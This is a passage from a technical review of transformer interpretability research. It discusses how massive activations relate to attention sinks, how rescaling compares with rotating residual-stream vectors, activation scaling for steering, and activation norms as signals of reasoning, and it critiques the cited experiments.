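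*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* makes a broader case for graded control. It argues that outliers in fixed channels serve to rescale the other components through RMSNorm, and that models rely on these outliers less when they have an explicit gate for rescaling. Entropy neurons use the same mechanism, which requires an outlier comparable in size to the rest of the vector. Outlier features, which are only fairly large and occur at many tokens, could meet this requirement. At a spike token, the other channels are already so close to zero that there is little left to rescale.

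## Attention sinks and their dependence on large activations

In most language models, the token with the massive activations also receives far more attention than its meaning warrants. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first in the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Xiao and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a model attending to a sliding window of recent tokens performs well only if it also keeps the sinks. Researchers had described the same pattern in 2019 as "null attention" or a "no-op".

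Attention sinks and massive activations regularly occur together, and removing the massive activations from a trained Llama model abolishes its sinks. But models trained with a different normalization develop about as many sinks with far smaller activations, so sinks in general don't require massive ones.

### The sink ratio

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the observation into a number. For each attention head, they average the weight that every position gives to the first token:

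α = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

Here Aᵢ is the weight from position i, and T is the number of tokens. A head counts as a sink head if α exceeds 0.3, and the sink ratio is the share of the model's heads that are sink heads. If every position spread its attention evenly, α would be only about 0.07 for a 64-token text.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
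| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks persist in meaningless text but disappear in three of the models when the text repeats a single token. Gu and colleagues proved that the repeated tokens all have identical vectors in these three models. Every token develops massive activations, so attention spreads over all of them rather than concentrating on one. GPT-2 XL adds a learned position vector to each embedding, which keeps its first token distinct.

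Sink ratios from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found a ratio of 46% in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B version. Measuring only the first token also misses sinks at other tokens, such as periods and newlines. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that certain models have further sinks that differ from those at the first token.

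### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to write a weighted average of value vectors into the residual stream even when no earlier token is relevant. It can keep this output small by putting most of its attention on a token whose value vector has a very small norm.

Barbero and colleagues give the example of a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head's output is large when the previous token is an apostrophe and small otherwise.

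Barbero and colleagues argue that models use sinks to switch off so many heads because this prevents over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors may become too similar to tell apart. Information travels from one token to another along a chain of attention weights, which multiply. If a sink takes 90% of the weight at every step, a three-step chain between other tokens carries at most a thousandth of the original influence.

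Their first piece of evidence is an experiment on Gemma 7B. They changed one word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start-of-text token, which normally acts as the sink. This evidence is hard to interpret because removing that token can break a model outright. In one of their own small models, trained with the token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

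The over-mixing account also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks in those trained on 128-token texts. The sink ratio rose with training text length and then leveled off.

A result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues fits this account poorly. They trained models with 7 billion parameters and varied which positions counted toward the loss. The sink ratio was 42% when positions 1 to 256 counted and 46% when positions 1 to 4,096 did. It dropped to 13% when only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, and to 1% when only positions 2,048 to 4,096 did. A model that predicts only from long contexts should be most at risk of over-mixing, yet these models had the fewest sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting a head ignore distant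 tokens when nearby ones are enough.

Both accounts assume that heads need a way to turn off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that sinks are necessary for trigger-conditional tasks, but the training experiments below show that models with another way to turn heads off develop few sinks.

### The lengths of queries, keys and values

An attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Normalization gives the stream vectors entering the block about the same length, but the block's query and key matrices then stretch some directions more than others. For example, a key matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second turns the normalized vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into keys of length 3 and 0.5.

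A very long key can prevent other keys from ever receiving the most attention. Suppose there are four keys, at (1, 1), (10, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The query (1, 1) points in the same direction as the first key but gives it a score of 2, while the long key scores 10. The query (0, 1) gives (0, 2) the highest score instead, and no query gives (1, 1) the highest score. If all four keys kept their directions but had the same length, √2, the query (1, 1) would give the first key the highest score, 2, against 1.41 for the next best.

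Brody and colleagues showed that normalization solves this problem. But their guarantee applies to the normalized residual stream vectors, and it holds after multiplication by a key matrix only if that matrix is invertible. Each head's key matrix in Llama-2-7B maps 4,096 numbers to 128, so it is not invertible, and some keys could in principle become unselectable again.

At least in Llama-3-8B, the first token becomes an attention sink because queries at other positions point in nearly the same direction as its key. Gu and colleagues measured this token after its massive activations had appeared. Its residual stream vector was much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values were much shorter. The product of query and key lengths was therefore comparatively small, so the high attention score came from the small angle between query and key.

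The length of the sink's value vector has a clearer effect. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters in which each head had an extra learned key that didn't belong to any token and whose value was fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to this key, and the loss was as low as before. The researchers then trained more models in which the fixed value had the same direction but a different length in each model.

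| Length of the fixed value | Heads with a sink at the additional key | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

When the additional key has a value vector with a large norm, attending to it adds a large vector to the residual stream, so a head can't use the key to leave the stream nearly unchanged. Models trained with such values used the first token as the attention sink again. They also developed massive activations again, which were absent when the fixed value was zero.

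### From a constant vector to a fixed key

Normalization turns all spike tokens into nearly the same vector, so their keys in any given head are also nearly the same. In Llama-2-7B, such a key is roughly 55.1 times one column of the key matrix minus 32.5 times another, regardless of the input text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens usually vary along only one or two dimensions of a head.

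This fixed key can attract attention from many positions only if their queries share a component that points toward it. Suppose the sink's key is (1, 0), two ordinary keys are (0, 3) and (0, −3), and most queries resemble (5, 1). Without the constant divisor, the scores for (5, 1) are 5, 3 and −3, which gives the sink 88% of the attention. The sink's key is only a third as long as the others, but its cosine with the query is 0.98. A query of (5, 4) gives scores of 5, 12 and −12, so nearly all the attention goes to the first ordinary key. The head therefore attends to the sink by default and attends elsewhere only when a query strongly matches another key.

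Query length matters here too. Doubling the query (5, 1) raises the sink's share from 88% to 98%.

Key matrices differ between heads, so the same spike vector can produce a sink in one head but not in another. In the sink heads that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, ordinary queries lay closer to the sink's key than to the other keys. In heads without a sink, the two distances were about equal.

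This mechanism doesn't need values in the thousands. Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 8 when the spike channel makes up the entire normalized vector, and all other contributions to the scores are zero. Suppose also that the sink token's remaining channels have a combined length of 20, and that the head can also attend to 50 other tokens.

| Value in the spike channel | Share of the vector's length | Score | Attention to the sink |
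|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 42% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 7.8 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 98% |

Attention to the sink rises steeply as the spike grows, until the spike's magnitude roughly equals that of the rest of the vector. Beyond that point, a larger spike barely increases attention to the sink.

### Signals in the unembedding's weakest directions

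The spike vector lies mostly in directions that the unembedding maps only weakly to the logits. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, sorted the directions of the residual stream by the unembedding's singular values and called the 5% with the smallest values dark. In Llama-2-13B, these are 256 of 5,120 directions, a broader set than the effective null space into which entropy neurons write.

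The feed-forward block of the fourth layer, which injects the model's massive activations, writes a very long and almost entirely dark vector at the first token. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers remove it and replace it with a prediction for the second token. Cancedda's explanation is that what a head takes from a sink should disturb the prediction as little as possible.

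He tested the link to sinks by editing the residual stream and measuring the loss on 405 short texts. After the fourth layer, removing dark components from every token raised the loss considerably. This could mean that all tokens use dark directions, so he exchanged those components between texts, at the same position and layer. Every text starts with the same token, so the exchange changed every token except the first. The dark directions no longer stood out as especially important, but they did when he removed them from the first token alone.

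The other weak directions affect the loss less as long as the sink stays intact. Cancedda kept the dark directions and removed the next weakest 25% after layer 12, which raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

The edited model tended to repeat itself, so he also suggests that models copy too much from earlier tokens when they lose their sinks. But removing random directions also produced repetitive text in his printed example, so repetition may just be a sign of damage. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the spike vector's length from that of its direction, since filtering out the dark component removes both.

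### Training models without massive activations

The most direct test of whether sinks need massive activations is to train models that can't easily produce them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7B Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training with one change at a time. In the table, "spike" is the largest activation.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
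| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
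| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much one block can add to the residual stream. It cut the spike to a seventh of its size and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one channel can't shrink the others and a spike can't produce a nearly constant vector. This model still used the first token as its sink and had the highest sink ratio of the three normalization designs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't identify what marks the first token in place of the spike.

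Larger spikes do not produce more sinks either. Turning off weight decay tripled the spike but lowered the sink ratio, and the model trained only on late positions had the largest spike but few sinks. Doubling the training text shrank the spike and raised the sink ratio. These results support the saturation in the attention example above and show that something other than spike size determines how many heads use a sink.

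Head dimension is one such factor. The sink ratio rose steadily from 4.1% to 46.0% as head dimension grew from 8 to 128. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to wider heads having more room to separate the sink's key from the others. Widening each head also increases the total size of the attention block, but the trend persisted when they reduced the number of heads to compensate.

Experiments with gates test the idea that sinks act as an off switch for attention heads. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between zero and one, so it can suppress that output without a sink. Gates that depended on the current stream vector nearly eliminated sinks and reduced the spike to 186. Fixed gates, which can't respond to the text, left most of the sinks in place. A single input-dependent gate shared by all heads gave an intermediate sink ratio of 31.2%.

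Gu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, so the attention weights don't have to add up to one. At 1 billion parameters, the sink ratio fell from 45% to 2.5% and massive activations disappeared, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. When they made the sigmoid attention weights in a smaller model add up to one, sinks returned.

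The experiments with gates, sigmoid attention and additional keys suggest that during training, sinks influence massive activations more than the reverse. Heads sometimes need to contribute almost nothing to the output, and a pre-norm model can make this possible by giving the first token a huge activation. Massive activations are less likely to develop in models that have an easier way to turn heads off. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on late positions had enormous activations and few sinks.

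### Removing massive activations from trained models

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) took a trained Llama-3-8B and removed only the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token. The norm of the first token's vector then stayed within twice that of other tokens, and the share of sink heads per layer fell from 85–100% to zero.

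The intervention removes the whole write, not just its excess length. It may also work indirectly. Mao and colleagues found the injecting block of a closely related model in the second layer, so removing the first layer's write could prevent the spike by removing its trigger. Either way, the sinks depend on something the write causes.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report that massive activations compress a model's representations. They measure compression by how evenly the squared length of all token vectors is spread over different directions. If one vector has a norm of 1,000 and 99 others have a norm of 10, the first accounts for 99% of the total, so the representations look compressed by definition. But the next block receives normalized copies of these vectors, which all have about the same length, so the measured compression is weak evidence about that block's input.

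In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) intervened more narrowly by holding the three largest spike channels at zero or at their median value after every layer, and measured the average attention to the first token.

| Model | Attention to first token, unchanged | Attention to first token, channels held | Loss, unchanged | Loss, channels held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
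| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |

In Llama-3-8B, the sink collapsed, while each token's attention to itself and to the previous token barely changed. The freed attention spread over the rest of the text. This suggests that the channels support the sink in particular, even though the model was badly damaged overall. Guessing uniformly among its 128,256 tokens would give a loss of 11.8. Holding three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18.

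GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks but lost much of their ability to predict text, so they must use the spike channels for something else. Li attributes the difference to architecture, because Llama uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm. But the three models also differ in size and training, so the cause could be something else. The experiment held only the three largest channels, and the remaining ones may be enough to mark the first token in the smaller models. It also used only eight sequences.

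Li's result for Pythia contrasts with that of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who report similar effects across models after removing whole writes. In Pythia-410M, massive activations build up in more than one stage, and removing one stage only partly reversed the compression. A write also has components outside the three largest channels, and the sink in Pythia could depend on those components.

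Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found that a sink can precede the extreme activation. They dated a sink to the first layer in which at least half the heads gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 in 10 texts and at layer 7 in 40, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, so it can't have caused the early sinks. A smaller outlier still might have, since Yang and Song counted only values above thresholds between 2,000 and 20,000.

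Yang and Song also edited the stream before a sink formed. The vectors of all tokens, with their average subtracted, form a matrix whose singular values measure how far the vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Yang and Song changed up to 32 of these values while keeping the total squared length constant. They made the edit after a layer had computed its attention, so it could affect only later layers.

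Compared with random edits of the same size, edits toward the pattern that normally precedes a sink slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and slightly strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The differences between opposite edits were −0.008, −0.015 and 0.056, respectively, on the researchers' scale of sink strength. In Qwen2.5, the next layer's queries matched the first token's key less well after the edit, and a spike vector has its effect at this same step. The arrangement of the other tokens' vectors can therefore also influence a sink.

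### Dependence in a trained model and necessity in training

Holding the spike channels in Llama-3-8B shows what the trained model's heads rely on, while training with sandwich normalization or DynamicTanh shows what heads could have learned to rely on.

During training, a model's query and key matrices adapt to a particular marker at the first token. If an intervention removes that marker after training, the queries still point toward a key that no longer exists, and the matrices are fixed, so they can't adapt to another marker. A model trained without that marker adapts to a different one. Massive activations can therefore cause sinks in Llama-3-8B without being necessary for sinks in transformers generally.

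None of these interventions shows that sinks depend on the exact size of the massive activations. Removing a write or setting its channels to zero changes both the direction and the length of the token's vector. Halving a spike of 2,000 would barely change the sink's key or the attention the sink receives, as in the attention example above.

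## Experiments that change the norm and keep the direction

Multiplying a token's whole vector by a positive number changes only its length, whereas deleting a massive activation also changes its direction. Rescaling results need careful interpretation because, in a pre-norm model, rescaling the residual stream at one token is equivalent to shrinking or enlarging every later write at that token.

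### A common yardstick for rescaling and rotation

Suppose an experimenter lengthens a vector by 10% in one run, rotates it by 30 degrees in another, and finds that the rotation does more harm. This is weak evidence that direction matters more than length, because percentages and degrees can't be compared directly, and the rotation moved the vector about five times as far.

Vardhan and Teja use the straight-line (L2) distance between the original vector and the edited one. They choose a displacement δ and make both edits move the vector by exactly that distance:

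rescaling: h ← αh, with α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖
rotation: h ← ‖h‖ (cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · v), with θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

Here ĥ is the direction of h, and v is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The formula for α follows from setting the change in length, |1 − α|·‖h‖, equal to δ. The formula for θ follows from the distance between two points an angle θ apart on a circle of radius ‖h‖, which is ‖h‖√(2 − 2 cos θ).

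Scaling or rotation can move a vector of norm 20 by 5 units. Scaling it by α = 0.75 or 1.25 changes its norm to 15 or 25. Rotation keeps its norm at 20 and turns it by 14.4 degrees, since cos θ = 1 − 25/800 = 0.969.

Two changes that move an activation equally far may not be equally unusual for the model. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measured how a typo changes the activation at the affected token in three models. On average the vector turned by 43 to 56 degrees, while its norm stayed about the same. For a vector of norm 20, that is a displacement of 15 to 19 units, nearly all of it from rotation. By this standard, a rotation of 14.4 degrees is small, while a 25% change in length, which moves the vector equally far, may be large.

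### Loss and agreement in Pythia-410M

Vardhan and Teja ran their main experiments on Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers and a stream 1,024 numbers wide. They edited the stream at every token position in each of layers 8 to 15, where typical norms are 15 to 25, and repeated everything with five random seeds. They measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. They also measured subject-verb agreement on 200 sentence pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", counting a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Without edits, the loss was 4.107 and the agreement accuracy was 89.5%.

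| Displacement | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, rotation | Ratio | Agreement, rescaling | Agreement, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | – | – |

Rotation raises the loss far more than rescaling does, but rescaling lowers agreement accuracy more. At a displacement of 5, accuracy falls by 20.4 percentage points with rescaling and 1.6 with rotation. Vardhan and Teja compare this to a double dissociation in neuropsychology, where one injury impairs one ability and a different injury impairs another. They conclude that direction and magnitude have partly separate roles.

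The architecture accounts for some of the gap in loss. A rotation immediately changes the next block's input, while a rescaling leaves it unchanged and has an effect only as later writes accumulate in the wrong proportion. The edits are also matched only at the first layer. At a displacement of 5, the rotated vectors were 35.9 units from those in the unedited run by layer 15, while the rescaled vectors were 12.7 units away. In the last layer, the distances were 123.8 and 38.9. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this contributes to the difference in loss.

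After rotations of 10 units, agreement accuracy is still 77%, even though the loss is about 11.2, worse than the 10.8 a model would get by assigning equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. The loss depends on the probability of the one correct token, while the agreement score depends only on which of two nearly identical sentences is more probable. Damage that lowers both sentences' probabilities equally raises the loss but doesn't change the agreement score. The crossover may therefore reflect the difference between the two measures as much as the difference between direction and length.

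### What clean activations repair

To find out how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja stored activations from an unedited run and inserted them into a run edited with a displacement of 5. In one experiment they restored the outputs of the attention blocks, and in another the outputs of both LayerNorms in each of layers 8 to 15.

| Edit | Added loss | Recovered with clean attention outputs | Recovered with clean LayerNorm outputs |
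|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3.61 | 28.4% | 13.7% |
| Rescaling | 0.68 | 15.2% | 29.9% |

They infer that direction acts largely through attention, and magnitude partly through LayerNorm. The percentages support this less well than they seem to, because rotation did five times as much damage as rescaling. In absolute terms, restoring the LayerNorm outputs removed more of the loss added by rotation (0.49) than of the loss added by rescaling (0.20).

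The term "LayerNorm pathway" is also misleading. Right after the first rescaling, the vector still points the same way, so LayerNorm's output is the same as in the unedited run and inserting the stored output changes nothing. The insertion only matters once blocks have added new outputs to the rescaled residual stream and changed its direction. From then on, the blocks in layers 8 to 15 receive the inputs they would have had without the edits, so they produce their normal outputs.

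But the edits still rescale the stream itself, so content from before layer 8 reaches layer 16 with too much or too little weight relative to newer writes. The remaining 70% of the damage must come from the effect of these altered proportions on the last eight layers and the final normalization. Vardhan and Teja suggest that it flows through residual connections and through feed-forward blocks, which they did not repair directly. Within layers 8 to 15, however, clean LayerNorm outputs do repair the feed-forward blocks, since these blocks have no other input.

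The two repairs also overlap, so their percentages do not measure two separate routes. An attention block reads only LayerNorm outputs, so restoring those outputs restores the block's output too. As expected, the LayerNorm repair recovers at least as much as the attention repair for rescaling, but it recovers half as much for rotation. This could happen if feed-forward blocks partly counteract a rotation when they receive the rotated input, since the LayerNorm repair keeps that input from reaching them, or if the attention repair covered more layers.

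### Eight edits with random signs

Vardhan and Teja choose at random whether each rescaling lengthens or shortens the vector, and report the average over both. Suppose a token's norm is 20 before each of the eight edits and the displacement is 5. Content from before layer 8 is then multiplied eight times by either 0.75 or 1.25, and the product ranges from 0.1 to 6.0. Content that enters the stream in layer 14 passes through only one or two edits. The intervention therefore randomly changes the relative weights of many layers' contributions, which is quite different from rescaling a vector once.

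Averaging over lengthening and shortening can also hide an effect. If lengthening raised the loss by 0.10 and shortening lowered it by 0.08, the average would be a rise of 0.01. The figure of 0.009 at a displacement of 1 could come from weak effects or from stronger ones that cancel. Separate results for lengthening and shortening would distinguish these cases. They are also needed to test whether the norm encodes something, because if it does, longer and shorter vectors should change behavior in opposite ways.

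At large displacements, some edits change the vector's direction as well as its norm. With a negative sign, a displacement of 20 multiplies a vector of norm 15 by 1 − 20/15 = −0.33, which reverses it. Vardhan and Teja state that the displacement must stay below the norm, and they consider this condition met because typical norms are 15 to 25. But a displacement of 20 exceeds some norms in that range, and a displacement of 15 equals the smallest. The rows for small displacements are more reliable.

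The rotations have a different weakness. A random direction in a 1,024-dimensional space corresponds to no particular feature, and vectors of the same norm can have very different effects depending on their direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added vectors of equal norm to a Qwen model. A direction taken from the model's natural change had an effect of 0.61 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.18 for a random direction. In a Llama model, only the specially constructed steering direction worked, and the natural direction did not.

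Rotating a vector from "singular subject" toward "plural subject" would probably harm agreement by much more than 1.6 points. The experiment therefore shows only that agreement withstands small random rotations, not that it depends little on direction. Vardhan and Teja mention structured rotations as an open question.

### Whether the norm encodes sentence structure

Vardhan and Teja propose that rescaling harms agreement in particular because the norm encodes parse depth, the number of steps between a word and the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. Finding the subject of a verb requires some knowledge of this tree. Words deeper in the tree did have slightly longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.142. Rescaling cut the correlation to 0.036, while rotation left it at 0.126.

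A correlation of 0.142 is statistically reliable in a large sample but accounts for only 2% of the variation in norm. Parse depth also varies with word class and position in the sentence, so the norm may be related to one of those instead. The drop after rescaling adds no evidence, because random changes to the norm weaken its correlation with any variable. A rotation preserves the norm, so it could disturb the correlation only by changing how later layers respond.

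The norm matters even less for classifiers trained to identify a token's part of speech. With six classes, random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full vector | 82.3% |
| Direction only | 81.6% |
| Norm only | 29.7% |

In a separate comparison by layer, the norm alone gave only 19% to 20% in layers 8, 12 and 16, but 33% to 40% near the input and in the last layer. The norm therefore carries almost no information about part of speech in the layers that Vardhan and Teja edited.

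They reconcile this with the agreement scores by distinguishing what a vector encodes from how the model uses it. On their account, direction holds the grammatical category, and magnitude regulates how strongly the category influences later computation. The arithmetic of pre-norm implies something close to the claim about magnitude, but it doesn't require the norm to encode parse depth or anything else. Suppose an early layer marks a noun as plural and later layers add other information at the same token. Agreement would then depend on the balance between these writes, and rescaling would upset that balance even if every token started with the same norm.

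Swapping norms between tokens would separate these possibilities. If the norm encodes depth, giving a shallow noun the norm of a deeper one should make the model treat it as more deeply embedded, and a verb might then agree with the wrong noun. Swapping norms between nouns of equal depth should have little effect. Vardhan and Teja note that other grammatical phenomena, such as long-distance dependencies, may respond differently from agreement.

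### Failures to generalize

The loss result held in a larger Pythia model and in Meta's OPT-1.3B, but not in TinyLlama-1.1B. The attention result held only within the Pythia family.

| Model | Normalization | Loss ratio, rotation to rescaling, at displacement 2 | Attention repair, rotation | Attention repair, rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | LayerNorm | 23.2 | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 56.8 | 23.8% | 2.0% |
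| OPT-1.3B | LayerNorm | 32.7 | 27.0% | 34.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | 0.2 | – | – |

In OPT, restoring attention repaired more of the damage from rescaling than from rotation, which contradicts the proposed link between direction and attention. In TinyLlama, rescaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation did. An instruction-tuned version of OPT behaved like the original, so Vardhan and Teja rule out instruction tuning as the reason for TinyLlama's reversal and suspect its use of RMSNorm.

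That explanation is doubtful because RMSNorm removes a vector's length just as LayerNorm does, and the mean that only LayerNorm subtracts is close to zero in most models. TinyLlama also has gated feed-forward blocks and different training data, so normalization is only one of several possible explanations.

A simpler possibility is that the same displacement is a larger relative change in a model with shorter vectors. If a vector has a norm of 2 and the displacement is 2, rescaling either doubles the vector or erases it, while the matched rotation turns it by 60 degrees. Erasing everything accumulated in a token's vector could easily do more harm than the rotation. Setting the displacement to a fixed fraction of each model's typical norm would test this.

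The same problem affects the comparison between the two Pythia models. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction matters relatively more in larger models. But in Pythia-410M the loss ratio is highest for the smallest displacements. If the vectors in Pythia-1.4B are longer, a displacement of 2 is smaller relative to their length and would give a higher ratio for that reason alone.

### Scaling single components

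An experimenter can also scale one block's write instead of the whole stream. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learned one number α for each chosen layer and token position and multiplied the activation vector there by

1 + βα

Setting β to 1 should make the model prefer the correct answer, and setting it to −1 should make it prefer a particular wrong one. An optimizer chose the values of α using three objectives: the preferred answer should flip with the sign of β, the probabilities of other tokens should stay the same, and most values of α should be near zero.

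Stoehr and colleagues used two tasks. In one, the prompt falsely states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital, so the model has to choose between Berlin and Paris. In the other, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to" with the right name. For comparison, they trained steering vectors, which add a learned vector at each location and so can change direction as well as length. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one location per layer and token, there are 912 scalars, while the steering vectors contain 1,459,200 numbers.

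In GPT-2 Small, the researchers tried many settings of both methods to find the best trade-offs. Scalars made up about half of the best settings for flipping the answer without affecting other tokens, and about 85% of the best settings for flipping it while editing few locations. The researchers conclude that scaling is often enough to steer a model on simple tasks.

One set of results on the capitals task is less favorable. In the next table, a score of zero means the answer always flips as intended, and lower scores are worse.

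| Method | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

With dynamic scalars, each α is the dot product of the activation's direction and a learned vector. The scalars can therefore depend on a token's content rather than its position, and they also work on prompts of different lengths. In this setting, they did nearly as well as steering vectors, and fixed scalars did clearly worse. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Stoehr and colleagues list the small, artificial tasks among the study's limitations.

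These results are less informative about the stream's norm than the method's name suggests, because scaling a write preserves the write's direction but not the stream's. For example, adding a write of (0, 5) to a stream of (10, 0) turns the stream by 26.6 degrees, and doubling the write turns it by 45 degrees. An activation scalar on a write therefore changes a coefficient along an existing direction, which should already matter under the linear representation hypothesis. The scalars can also be negative enough to reverse a vector.

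Some of the experiments scaled the residual stream itself, which changes only its norm as long as the factor is positive. In GPT-2 XL, the learned scalars increased the norm at tokens that named the correct answer and reduced it at tokens that named the wrong one. Attention reads the normalized vector, so a longer vector doesn't attract more attention or send more information to later tokens. Lengthening it only makes later writes at that token change less of what earlier layers wrote there.

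Steering vectors trained five times on the same prompt pointed in a different direction each time, but the pattern of norm changes across layers and tokens was more stable. The location and strength of an edit may therefore be easier to reproduce than its direction. For comparison, the researchers also used scores from other interpretability methods as scalars. On an example prompt, scores from activation patching flipped the answer, but scores from direct logit attribution did not.

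### Norms as signals of reasoning and uncertainty

A norm can be a useful signal even if it has no causal effect. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose it as a measure of how intensively a model is reasoning. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They then picked out the directions that were more active when a model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

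In several Qwen3 models, both the norm and the activity of these reasoning features rose sharply in the last quarter of the layers. The rank correlation between the two was 0.84 to 0.88 in four models, including a Llama model. In that last quarter, the norm also correlated with the entropy of the prediction (0.52 to 0.67), so longer vectors tended to go with less certain predictions.

The high correlation with reasoning features is partly an artifact of the method. It is calculated across all layers, and any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate. A feature's activity is also roughly proportional to the length of the vector the autoencoder receives, so longer vectors produce higher activity even if their directions don't change.

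Zhang and colleagues also prove that the norm gives upper and lower bounds on the total increase in reasoning features. The proof assumes that the reasoning component is nearly perpendicular to the rest of the vector. They measured a length of about 117 for the reasoning component and about 186 for the rest. If the two are exactly perpendicular, adding the reasoning component raises the norm from 186 to 220. Any other perpendicular component of length 117 would raise it by the same amount, so one can't attribute a rise in norm to reasoning without knowing that nothing else has changed.

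To test for causation, the researchers multiplied unusually long vectors in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1. As a control, they did the same to the vectors of an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. In Qwen3-14B, shrinking the long vectors reduced performance on reasoning benchmarks much more than shrinking random ones, at every share of tokens they tried. They regard this as strong causal evidence that the norm is tied to reasoning.

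The experiment is strong evidence that the tokens with long vectors matter. But these were often words such as "if", "but" and "so", where almost any severe disturbance might disrupt an argument. The control varies which tokens are edited, so it can't show that the length of their vectors caused the effect. A better control would disturb the same tokens in another way, for example by rotating their vectors. The edit is also extreme, since dividing a vector by ten has the same effect as making every later write at that token ten times larger. Reducing each long vector to the average norm of its layer would be a milder test.

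The link with entropy has more than one possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite work on image classifiers, where training lengthens vectors to raise the score of the correct class, but in a language model the final normalization removes that length before the unembedding. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that words that were hard to learn may have longer vectors because they received stronger corrections during training. Entropy neurons are another possible explanation, because they write into the effective null space, which makes the stream longer and the prediction less certain. But the known entropy neurons are mostly in the last layer, while the correlation covers a quarter of the network.

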